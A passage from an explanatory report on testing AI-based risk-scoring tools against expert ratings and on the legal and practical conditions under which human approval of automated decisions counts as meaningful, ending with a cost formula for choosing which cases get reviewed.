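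An overall accuracy figure is not enough for this comparison. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) tested automated classification on scenarios with known risk levels. When the classifier labelled a scenario high-risk, it was right 82% of the time, and it found 88% of the high-risk scenarios. The 12% it missed could become false clearances. The lower levels, limited and minimal risk, were hard to tell apart, and the result often depended on keywords.

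The clinical study shows that a buyer who relies on overall agreement can choose the wrong tool. Of the four models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed best with the clinicians' majority view, at 0.82, and its repeated runs agreed with each other at 0.97. But it caught 77% of the ratings that the clinicians had marked as "high potential for harm", the lowest share of the four. GPT-5.2 had lower overall agreement, at 0.78, but caught 85%. If missing a danger is the worse mistake, GPT-5.2 was the better choice, even though its runs were less consistent.

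In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) separated repeatability from correctness more directly by using questions with known answers. They generated sets of predicted probabilities and asked nine language models to describe each set in words. The models picked one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and another for how certain the prediction was. Each model did every task ten times.

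GPT-5.4 chose the same phrases every time, giving it a perfect consistency score of 1.0. Its calibration score was 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for certainty, and no model scored above 0.40 on the certainty task. The models mostly chose moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain", regardless of how tightly the numbers clustered. Supplying the exact values behind the numbers did not help.

Calibration has a narrower meaning in this experiment. The score measures whether stronger phrases go with higher values, and it penalises a model that leaves some phrases unused. Using a different measure of uncertainty raised GPT-5.4's score from 0.37 to 0.57, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The experiment also tested wording, not ratings of AI systems. Still, an approver who reads "somewhat certain" in a generated assessment has reason to ask what the phrase is based on.

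Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. For most models, a higher temperature made the answers less consistent but slightly better calibrated. A supplier could therefore improve its repeatability figures by lowering the temperature, without making the tool more accurate.

### Five models and 50 professionals

*Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (Pinto, Labaki and Miani, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of language models with people on risk scores. Its 18 scenarios, written for the study, concern the security of a fictional supplier that wants access to a company's network. Each scenario covers one of the CIS Controls, a widely used list of security practices, and gives a question and the supplier's answer. Most answers are favourable, but in some the supplier admits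 a gap. In one, it says that its software inventory covers about 85% of its software and that staff update it by hand.

Fifty professionals and five language models from 2025 (Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ChatGPT 5, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek V3.1) rated the risk in each scenario from 0 to 10. Each model rated each scenario five times in separate conversations, and the researchers averaged the five ratings.

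The professionals' average score was 3.60 and the models' was 1.94. The models' average was lower in all 18 scenarios, but the two sets of scores tended to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.81, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

A gap of 1.66 points may look modest on a scale of 10. Its effect becomes clear if a company sends every scenario with a score of 3 or more to a reviewer and clears the rest:

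| Whose average score | Mean | Scenarios sent to review |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 professionals | 3.60 | 17 of 18 |
| 32 senior and specialist professionals | 3.87 | 17 of 18 |
| 18 other professionals | 3.12 | 11 of 18 |
| All five models | 1.94 | 3 of 18 |
| ChatGPT 5 alone | 2.92 | 5 of 18 |

If the company used the models' average, it would send only the software inventory, staff training and the supplier's management of its own suppliers to review. It would automatically clear 14 scenarios that the professionals' average would have sent to a reviewer, including the handling of security flaws, which the professionals rated second highest.

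The exact count depends on the rule's cutoff and on rounding. Two of the professionals' 17 scenarios have a published average of 3.0, so a rule of "above 3" would send them only 15. Based on the figures for the two subgroups, one of these averages is 2.98 before rounding.

Lowering the models' cut-off to 1.15 would have removed the difference and sent the same 17 scenarios to review. The models' ranking was useful even though their scores were low, as with the tool in the calibration table. But the company would need the professionals' ratings to find that cut-off, and it might not work for another supplier. The correlation also depends heavily on the software inventory scenario, which both groups rated highest by a clear margin. Without it, the correlation falls to about 0.66.

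The data from Pinto and colleagues show only that these models gave lower scores than these professionals. The researchers conclude that the models systematically underestimate risk and that people must oversee them, but the supplier is fictional, so no breach or audit can show whether 1.94 or 3.60 was closer to the truth. The supplier's answers describe a fairly well-run company, so a low score might be reasonable.

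The professionals also disagreed with one another. Their ratings had an average standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 2.44 points. Someone one standard deviation below the mean would give about 1.2, which is lower than the models' average, and someone equally far above it would give about 6. With 50 people, the gap between the two means is unlikely to be due to chance, but a company that relies on one professional could get either rating.

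Only 21 of the 50 respondents gave information security as their field, and five of those 21 worked in risk management. The senior group gave higher scores, which the paper attributes to expertise, but without a correct score for comparison, this could equally be caution. The paper's statistical test found no significant difference between the less senior group and ChatGPT 5, although the accompanying text describes every difference as significant.

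Part of the gap may come from the scale. The instructions said only that 0 meant low risk and 10 meant high risk, so one rater's 2 could mean the same as another's 4. The researchers did not try more detailed instructions, and newer models have since replaced all five. Human review may well be needed, but a company cannot use this experiment to determine how much review it needs or how to correct its own tool's scores.

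### Models can also score too high

Results from another area of security point in the opposite direction. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) gave eight mostly older models 240 reports of software flaws. Outside researchers had written the reports about flaws they found, then agreed on a CVSS severity with the affected vendors. With the best instructions, the models chose the correct severity level for 49.6% of the reports. Always answering "medium" would have been correct for 39.2%.

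Most of the errors were overestimates. Under every set of instructions, each model overestimated the severity of at least 45% of the reports. When the instructions included a worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws as low-severity. Feng and colleagues point out that one plausible line of attack is enough to justify a high score, while a low score requires evidence that nothing worse is possible, which reports rarely supply.

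The two studies' results may have a common explanation, because in both the models' scores leaned in the direction that suited the writer. People who report flaws usually earn more for severe ones, so they describe what an attacker could do. Suppliers who answer a security questionnaire want to look safe, and Pinto and colleagues wrote their scenarios to reflect this. Neither study tested this explanation across both kinds of text, but a company whose tool reads suppliers' own documents should consider it.

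The human scores are not a very reliable reference here either. Feng and colleagues examined four reports that each had two published severity labels, and the labels disagreed on three of them.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change the risk of ransomware attacks on small companies. They put the same questions to five simulated experts, each of them Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a different professional profile. Both groups gave numerical estimates of how many attackers there would be, how many attempts each would make in a year, how likely an attempt was to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack would do.

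The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average. Their estimates of the other quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. These differences compound because the quantities are multiplied together. If the estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage are each half the human estimates, the estimated total risk is an eighth. In some cases, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were more than ten times as high as the simulated ones.

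The simulated experts also differed less among themselves than the human experts did, but they were five profiles of one model rather than five independent opinions, so their closer agreement does not indicate confidence. The human estimates are not a firm reference either, because the nine experts were a convenience sample and one of them apparently overlooked the starting figure and gave an estimate three times lower. No record of actual attacks yet shows which group was closer.

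### Changing one relevant fact

This test requires only a change whose effect everybody can predict, so it needs no outcome data or panel of experts. Pinto and colleagues ran a crude version before their main experiment, giving five models sets of answers that were all "yes", all "no" or a mixture. All five responded sensibly. A tool that failed such a test would be useless, but passing it doesn't show that a tool can handle the smaller differences that matter in real cases.

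In the ransomware study, the researchers told simulated experts that an AI system could complete a certain hacking task and every easier one. For harder tasks, the simulated experts sometimes gave lower estimates of the added risk, although a more capable system should not be less dangerous. The human experts' estimates of total risk rose steadily with task difficulty. Murray and colleagues note that the humans saw all the tasks together, which may have helped them keep their estimates consistent, and that the study's ranking of the tasks by difficulty may be imperfect.

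A good tool should also give the same score when nothing relevant has changed. One of the software flaws that Feng and colleagues examined let a user change an account's email address without entering a password. A leading model given the original report inferred that an attacker could take over the account, which the report never claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1. When the researchers rearranged the report to separate the reporter's claims from the observed effect, the same model scored it 4.2. Both scores count as medium severity, but in an organisation with a cut-off at 5, whether anyone reviewed the case would have depended on the report's layout.

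The hospital could test its own tool with pairs of files that differ in one respect:

| Change to the waiting-list file | What the score should do |
|---|---|
| Nurses can no longer change the order at weekends | Rise |
| The system also ranks heart patients | Rise |
| The answer on training data changes from "checked, no problem found" to "unknown" | Not fall |
| The supplier's description is more enthusiastic but contains the same facts | Stay the same |
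| The product has a different name | Stay the same |

The row on training data catches faults in fixed rules as well as in language models, such as Canada's rule for unknown answers.

### The test record a buyer should demand

A supplier's claim that its tool is "95% accurate" could refer to any of these tests, or to a set of cases in which almost every system was low risk. The buyer should ask for the following, with numbers of cases and not only percentages:

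| Part of the record | Minimum content |
|---|---|
| What the supplier tested | The versions of the tool and its underlying model, the instructions and settings, the date and the source of the cases |
| Repeat runs | The number of runs per case and how many cases changed risk level, with cases near a threshold shown separately |
| Assessors | A table of who rated what, kappa, and the questions that caused the most disagreement |
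| Other tools | A comparison with at least one tool that uses a different model or method, listing every case that one rated low and the other high |
| Expert findings or outcomes | Who supplied them, whether they had seen the tool's score and how well they agreed with one another |
| Missed dangers | The number of high-risk cases in the test and how many of them the tool rated lower |
| Calibration | For each risk level, how many systems turned out to have a serious problem |
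| Changed facts | Each pair of files, the expected effect and the actual one |

A test should include enough high-risk cases to show how often the tool misses them. If it includes only ten, a tool that misses one in five high-risk cases still has about an 11% chance of catching all ten.

The buyer should include some of its own cases in the test. Before signing a contract, the hospital could take 30 past projects that its specialists have examined, remove the conclusions from the files and run them through the tool. It should keep those files and run them again whenever the supplier changes the model, the questions or the weights, to see which risk levels have changed.

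## What law and supervisors require of the human decision

Testing a score does not determine who may act on it. Several laws require a person to take part in certain decisions, but nearly all concern decisions about people, such as whether someone gets a loan, a job or an operation. Few cover the decision to buy or switch on an AI system.

The nurse and the medical director in the hospital are therefore in different legal positions. The nurse approves an order that determines how long individual patients wait, so data protection law and the EU's AI Act may govern what the nurse must know and be able to do. The medical director approves software, and the score of 12 describes that software rather than a person, so the right to a human decision does not apply. Laws on automated decisions generally do not require the director's approval, but the hospital's own rules may, as Australia's policy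 does for federal agencies.

### When these laws reach a tool that rates AI systems

A risk management tool can still come under these laws if its output directly affects a person or a company, or if the tool itself is a kind of system that a law or supervisor covers:

| Use of the tool | Rule that could apply | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor scores employees on how safely they use AI agents, and a bad score ends their contract | GDPR Article 22 and AI Act Article 14 | The decision is about a person, and the AI Act treats many systems that evaluate workers as high-risk |
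| A monitor stops a surgical robot when its risk score passes a limit | AI Act Article 14 | The monitor may be a safety component of a regulated product |
| A Canadian department rates a company's AI product to decide whether to license it | Canada's directive on automated decisions | A company can be a client, and a licence affects its legal interests |
| A large US bank estimates losses from its AI systems with a statistical model | US guidance on model risk | The tool is itself a model |

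A tool can fall into one of these rows after purchase if its use changes. A company might buy the first monitor to rate AI agents and later use the same scores to discipline the staff who run them. The tool would then be used for decisions about people, possibly without anyone having reviewed the change.

For other tools, the rules are a useful model of good practice. Courts and regulators have had to work out when a person's approval of a machine's output is real, and anyone judging an approval workflow has to do the same.

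### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

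An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", according to guidelines the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, which the Spanish regulator (AEPD) quotes in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. Having an employee approve each output is therefore not enough to stop a decision from being "solely" automated. The decision is still solely automated if the employee routinely applies automated profiles without influencing the result, but not if they treat the output as a recommendation and take other factors into account.

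The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, when it held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. Had the court accepted this argument, the applicant would have had no way to get an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have counted as making a decision and the bank could not explain the score.

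SCHUFA's score was about a person, so the ruling does not cover a score given to an AI system. The ruling would matter to the hospital if an outside company ranked the patients and the surgeons almost always followed its list. The company could then be making the automated decisions, even though surgeons had nominally approved every list.

The court's reasoning is also useful for judging a risk management tool. The court looked at how much the score determined the outcome, even though the bank had employees who could in principle have ignored the score. An organisation can apply this test to its own approver by asking what, apart from the score, has ever changed the approver's decision.

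### How regulators recognise meaningful involvement

The 2018 guidelines require oversight to be more than "a token gesture". The person overseeing a decision must have the authority and competence to change it and must consider all the relevant data. National regulators have turned this into more detailed tests, and the AEPD's are the easiest to apply to a workflow.

The AEPD's test of authority is whether the person can alter the outcome. In its example, a prisoner applies for parole with a report that includes an algorithm's prediction of reoffending. A prison officer handles the case but cannot change the prediction or the judge's decision, so the officer's involvement does not count. In the hospital, a specialist who can only add comments to the tool's assessment would be in a similar position.

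Competence means being able to evaluate this kind of decision and knowing the limits of the system that proposed it. General training in AI would not be enough to dispute an automated diagnosis, for instance, which requires training in the relevant medical specialty.

The AEPD also looks for pressure that discourages reviewers from disagreeing with the system. An organisation might limit how many outputs a reviewer may dispute, let disputes harm the reviewer's career, or have spent so much on the system that nobody wants to question it. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), from the Dutch Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gives the example of an insurance intermediary that tells both its software designers and its human assessors not to favour policyholders too often. The assessors handle every claim, but the instruction restricts what they can decide.

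The Dutch regulator asks whether assessors have, or can get, information that the algorithm lacks. A program might flag a payment as fraudulent because someone misplaced a comma, or treat a missing address as suspicious when the person has a protected address. An assessor who sees only the program's data and score is unlikely to notice such mistakes. The hospital's specialist does well on this test, having discovered the weekend lock by trying the software rather than rereading the form.

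Extra information does not always improve a decision. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens points out that human assessors bring their own biases, and that asking for more data can burden the person concerned. It also shows how hard it is to defend a judgement against a number, using the example of an interviewer who doubts an applicant's leadership when an algorithm has rated it 9 based on the cover letter. The interviewer may give way because the 9 looks better supported than an impression from a conversation. A reviewer who thinks a risk score of 6 is too low faces the same problem, so a workflow that accepts only quantified objections will exclude some valid ones.

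The person must be able to intervene before the decision takes effect and must have enough time for each case. The AEPD calculates that someone overseeing 100 reports of 100 pages every day would need to read 21 pages a minute.

The hospital's plan does badly on this test. The nurse's weekly check of the bottom tenth of the list would cover 900 patients, which allows two and a half minutes for each even if the nurse did nothing else in a 37.5-hour week. That may be enough to spot an obviously misplaced referral, but not to read a long medical history or to seek further information when a record is thin, which is when the nurse would most need it.

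None of these regulators sets a numerical threshold. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says that its March 2025 consultation draft is not a checklist and that the circumstances of each case are decisive. The tests are more useful for identifying human approval that cannot work than for proving that it does work.

### The United Kingdom after the 2025 Act

The UK kept the GDPR's rules when it left the EU and has since loosened them. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the general prohibition on significant decisions made solely by automated means with a requirement for safeguards. Organisations must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions" to a right of challenge,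 as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026).

Stricter conditions remain for special category data, which include health records. According to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* (2026), under one permitted route the law must require or authorise the decision and a substantial public interest condition must also apply. A UK hospital that wanted its waiting-list system to decide alone would therefore gain much less from the reform than a shop or an employer.

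Under the 2025 Act, a decision is solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. When judging whether there was such involvement, an organisation must consider how far profiling produced the decision. On 31 March 2026, the ICO opened a consultation on draft guidance about the new rules. The draft covers what counts as a solely automated decision, which lawful basis to use and what each safeguard requires. Regulations that took effect on 12 May 2026 also require the ICO to prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

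The new rules still give organisations a reason to overstate human involvement, because claiming it exempts them from providing the safeguards. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, notes that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support". It cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight.

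Those figures describe what organisations believe or are willing to report. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, the ICO spoke with 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions without realising it. Thirty employers are not a representative sample, and the survey covered uses of AI well beyond recruitment, so the two results do not contradict each other. But they give an auditor good reason to examine the work itself when an organisation answers "yes" to a question about human review.

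### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The GDPR limits the decisions an organisation may make without human involvement. Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The supplier can build them into the product or specify them for the customer to carry out.

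The people assigned to oversight must be able, as appropriate, to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

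The Act mentions automation bias particularly for systems that supply information or recommendations for human decisions. Most risk management tools do this, though few are high-risk systems under the Act. But the Act requires only that the supplier enable people to stay aware of the bias. A warning on the screen might satisfy this requirement, and a reviewer who knows about automation bias can still miss an error. Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate (the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch).

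For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face from a distance, the Act requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border uses. A separate article requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This requirement closely resembles the regulators' tests under the GDPR.

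These duties do not yet apply. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules now apply from these dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Start date |
|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists in Annex III, such as many in recruitment, credit and access to public services | 2 December 2027 |
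| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and machinery | 2 August 2028 |

The date that applies to the waiting-list system depends on how the law classifies it. If the system counts as a medical device that needs an outside body's assessment, the later date applies. If it helps determine who is eligible for a public health service, the earlier date may apply. A hospital signing a multi-year contract in December 2026 should settle the classification first, because adding an override or a better display later may require the supplier's cooperation.

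GDPR Article 22 already applies, so the delay to the AI Act does not allow anyone in the EU to replace human decisions about people with nominal approvals.

### Canada's requirements by level

Canada ties human involvement to the risk level that its scoring tool produces. In the April 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the requirements were as follows:

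| Level | Who makes the final decision about the client | Who approves operation of the system | Staff training |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | The system may decide without direct human involvement | No special approval | None |
| II | The system may decide without direct human involvement | No special approval | Documentation on design and function |
| III | A person, with specific points for intervention along the way | The deputy head, the department's most senior official | Documentation and completed courses |
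| IV | A person, with specific points for intervention along the way | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |

The government proposed changes to the directive in November 2024 and amended it in June 2025, so a department should check the current version for the requirements at its level. Under the 2023 text, a senior official, normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the program, was responsible at every level for completing the assessment and publishing its results.

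The directive distinguishes between two easily confused approvals. One person makes decisions about individual clients, perhaps hundreds of times a week. The deputy head or the Treasury Board decides once whether the system may operate, which is similar to the medical director's decision.

Unlike Article 22, the Canadian directive still applies when an official makes the final decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any system that gives an officer a score, summary or recommendation during the decision process. A department therefore cannot avoid the assessment by adding a reviewer. The guide excludes a system that only applies a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18, because it does not replace anyone's judgement.

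When a score determines whether a person must make the decision, an error in the score can remove the person who might have noticed it. A single mitigation point can move a system from Level III to Level II. If the 2023 requirements still apply at those levels, a person then no longer has to make the final decision, and the deputy head no longer has to approve the system. The same could happen when a team enters the lowest-scoring answer because it does not know the facts. An organisation that copies the Canadian model should have someone confirm the level before using it to determine who else looks at the case.

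### What US bank supervisors expect

In April 2026 three federal agencies replaced the guidance they had used since 2011 on how US banks should check models that estimate credit losses and other risks. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

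The guidance covers complex quantitative methods that use statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic and software with fixed rules that are not based on such theories. A footnote also excludes agentic AI and generative AI, including language models, because both are new and changing quickly.

Under these definitions, a weighted questionnaire for rating AI systems is probably outside the guidance because it follows fixed rules. A language model that writes assessments is outside because it is generative, but a statistical model that estimates the chance of an incident from past cases could be inside. Yet a bank might use all three for the same decision, and the two excluded tools could influence it more.

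Tools excluded from SR 26-2 are still supervised. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, generative and agentic AI remain subject to the general expectations for risk management and governance that apply to banks. In November 2026, one of the three agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, gave its examiners a framework that addresses such systems more directly. The framework, OCC (2026), uses "Super Intelligence", the current US administration's term for AI in general.

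Under the OCC framework, controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, while the system's technical sophistication matters less. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may pose a greater risk than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the framework's distinction between a human in the loop and a human on the loop, who monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The framework creates no new requirements for banks, so a bank can choose between the two based on the consequences, the volume of cases and how easily it can reverse a mistake.

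The most useful idea for a risk management tool is SR 26-2's "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to remain objective and enough standing in the organisation to get something changed. The hospital's clinical safety specialist had the expertise to discover the weekend lock. The specialist would lack independence if they reported to the surgery manager who wanted the system, and would have too little standing if the medical director could ignore the finding without giving a reason.

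SR 26-2 also advises banks to check how models perform against real outcomes, particularly when a model's design relies heavily on expert judgement. Canada's question weights are such a case. Under the guidance, a bank should still understand how a product works and monitor its results when the supplier keeps its code or data secret. A buyer of a risk management tool could reasonably adopt both practices, whatever its size or industry.

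### Can a mandate for human oversight do harm?

All these rules assume that a suitable person with enough authority and time can improve on the machine's output or at least stop its worst mistakes. Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some required officials to keep their discretion, and others required meaningful human input.

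Green argues that people generally cannot provide the oversight that these policies require. They are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and their overrides often make decisions less accurate. Explanations and training have not reliably solved the problem. If this is right, the policies also do harm by legitimising systems too flawed to use. An agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, it can blame that person, even though its leaders chose the algorithm and its supplier built it.

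Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives could then review the agency's case and reject the system. Regulators, by contrast, accept human involvement if the person has certain powers and resources. A nurse with authority, training and an hour for each patient could pass the regulators' tests and still miss the algorithm's errors.

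Financial regulators have expressed related doubts. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, had suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more than keeping a human in the loop. This view makes practical sense because a person cannot usefully approve each of several thousand automated decisions an hour, but a bank can still hold a named executive responsible for the limits within which the system makes them.

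The doubts apply most strongly to the claim that human approval makes a system safe. An organisation still needs a responsible person, because review and accountability serve different purposes. Review is supposed to find errors, and an organisation can test whether it does. Someone has to answer for the waiting-list system whether the nurse catches 90% of the misplaced patients or none.

Accountability can also exist in name only, when an approver who cannot understand the evidence, delay the purchase or refuse it is just a convenient person to blame. The medical director must be able to ask for better evidence and withhold approval until it arrives, but does not need to repeat the specialist's work. Green's criticism also affects who should be held responsible. If the nurse misses a patient during a check that allows two and a half minutes for each record, the medical director who accepted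 that check as a control should have to explain why it seemed sufficient.

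## Deciding which cases a tool may clear alone

The law rarely specifies who must approve an AI system, so most organisations have to decide for themselves which cases can skip human review. They can do this in three steps. First, they list the decisions that always go to a person. Second, they work out how likely a serious problem must be in the remaining cases before a review is worth its cost. Third, they audit enough of the cases the tool rated low to show that the actual chance of a serious problem in them is below that threshold.

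### Decisions that no score may settle

Six kinds of decision should go to a person whatever the score.

Someone has to answer for the decision to accept residual risk. Clearing a system automatically also means accepting a small residual risk, but a person can accept it in advance for a defined class of systems. The hospital's medical director could do so for scheduling software that has no access to patient data. A system outside the class needs its own decision, even if its score is just as low.

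Granting an exception means letting a project break a rule, for example by going live before a required trial. If the tool could grant exceptions, a team that learned which answers produce one could avoid any rule the tool applies. Managers may be kinder to senior or persistent colleagues, which is the argument for letting software decide. An organisation can reduce this unfairness by writing the exceptions it keeps granting into the rules, which the tool can then apply to everyone.

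Some uses can cause irreversible harm, such as death, permanent injury or the publication of someone's medical history. But almost any system could cause such harm through a long enough chain of events. Even a scheduling program could make someone miss a cancer appointment. The rule should therefore cover only harm that a single failure could cause directly, before anyone could step in.

A tool's test results are also weak evidence of how it will perform in uses unlike those tested. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined models that interpret geographic data. Setting aside the least confident 10% of predictions improved accuracy on familiar data, but the gain fell to zero as the data became less familiar, because the models assigned high confidence to their new errors. Every new system is unfamiliar in some respect, so a rule that reserves unfamiliar cases for a professional could reserve everything.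 To prevent that, the organisation has to name the features that count when judging familiarity, such as the system's purpose, its data, the people it affects and what it can do without approval.

Missing facts are a problem because a language model may give an answer anyway. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) removed the correct answer from each of 500 medical exam questions and added the option "insufficient information". The five models tested, which included GPT-5, differed widely in how often they chose that option, and some kept giving wrong answers with high confidence. Newer models may do better. Nearly every file has gaps, so sending every incomplete case to a person would mean reviewing nearly everything. To reduce the number, the tool can score each case using the worst plausible answer to every unknown. A person then has to find out the missing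 facts only if this raises the risk level.

The last kind is a disputed classification. When a project team and a reviewer disagree about the risk level, running the tool again only repeats the disputed output. A person can give reasons for a ruling, and the organisation can turn those reasons into guidance for the next case. The ruling itself may be no more reliable than the tool's output, given that CVSS users split roughly 60 to 40 on the same question about the same flaw. The higher level should apply until the person rules, so that nobody gains time by starting a dispute.

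Someone has to build these reservations into the workflow as fixed rules. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's institutions, warns against assuming that automated systems will refer atypical cases to a person. In one of its examples, designers have to make a welfare system stop and alert a person when income records conflict with the declared income.

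### When a review is worth its cost

For all other cases, the organisation can compare the cost of reviewing with the cost of not reviewing. The comparison needs four quantities:

- p, the chance that a case with this score is truly high risk
- L, the loss from a false clearance
- c, the cost of a review
- d, the reviewers' detection rate.

If the tool clears the case, the expected loss is pL. If a person reviews it, the organisation pays c for certain. Reviewers still miss a share 1 − d of the high-risk cases, which adds an expected loss of p(1 − d)L. Review is cheaper when

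c + p(1 − d)L < pL

Subtracting p(1 − d)L from both sides leaves c < pdL, so review pays when

p > c/(dL)

Suppose a review costs $600, a false clearance costs $200,000 and reviewers catch 60% of high-risk cases. The organisation should review any case whose chance of being high risk is above 600 ÷ (0.6 × 200,000), or 0.5%. If reviewers catch only 30%, this threshold doubles to 1%.

A case with a 0.8% chance of being high risk falls between the two thresholds:

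| Choice | Cost of review | Expected loss from a false clearance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic clearance | $0 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| Review that catches 60% | $600 | $640 | $1,240 |
| Review that catches 30% | $600 | $1,120 | $1,720 |

The weaker review is no longer worth $600, but automatic clearance is as dangerous as before, with an expected loss of $1,600. The threshold has risen only because the review has got worse. A manager could therefore halve the time reviewers get for each file, watch the detection rate fall and then use the formula to justify reviewing fewer files. An organisation whose reviewers miss 70% of high-risk cases should first try to improve the review. If it can't, it may have to restrict the systems or reject some of them.

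L is usually the hardest input to estimate, so the organisation should try a range of values. With the other figures unchanged, a loss of $50,000 gives a threshold of 2% and a loss of $2 million gives 0.05%. A case with a 3% chance of being high risk needs a review at either end of that range, so the exact loss doesn't affect the decision. The cost of review should include delay and the occasional harmless system that a reviewer wrongly blocks. An average loss also hides rare catastrophes, which is another reason to have a person decide cases that could cause irreversible harm.

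The cost of a review also varies. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models experts with limited capacity, so the cost of sending them a case depends on how busy they are. If the hospital's only clinical safety specialist has 30 files waiting, one more file delays every file behind it. Including that delay in the formula raises the threshold in busy months, even though the systems are no safer then. The hospital would do better to let a low-priority purchase wait or pay for a second specialist.

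### Proving that the tool is below the threshold

The organisation still has to find out what p is for the cases it wants to clear, because a "low risk" label does not show that p is below the 0.5% threshold. In the earlier calibration example, 12% of the systems in the lowest group had a serious problem, which is 24 times that threshold.

The rule of three gives a estimate of how much evidence is needed. If experts audit n randomly chosen clearances and find no high-risk cases, the organisation can be 95% confident that the true rate of high-risk cases among clearances is below about 3/n. If the rate were p, the chance of n clean audits in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. To show that the rate is below 0.5%, the organisation needs about 600 audits with no misses, or about 950 in total if the experts find one.

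A small sample with no errors is weak evidence that a tool rarely makes mistakes. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) checked 25 answers that an automatic grader had passed and agreed with the grader every time. Sánchez estimates that up to about 13% of the answers the grader passed could still have been wrong.

The number of audits depends on what is at stake:

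| Loss from a false clearance | Threshold, if c = $600 and d = 0.6 | Clean audits needed |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 5% | 60 |
| $200,000 | 0.5% | 600 |
| $2 million | 0.05% | 6,000 |

These figures hold only if auditors recognise every high-risk case. If they catch only 60%, the organisation needs 1,000 clean audits instead of 600. An audit should therefore be more thorough than an ordinary review.

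The audited cases must also be new to the tool. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for AI agents that would work here too. The organisation chooses its threshold using one set of cases, freezes it and tests it on a second set. If the threshold fails, the organisation cannot adjust it and retest it on the same cases, because it would then be fitting the threshold to them. Ten departments that use the same chatbot do not provide ten independent pieces of evidence. When the supplier replaces the tool's model, the count of audited cases should start again.

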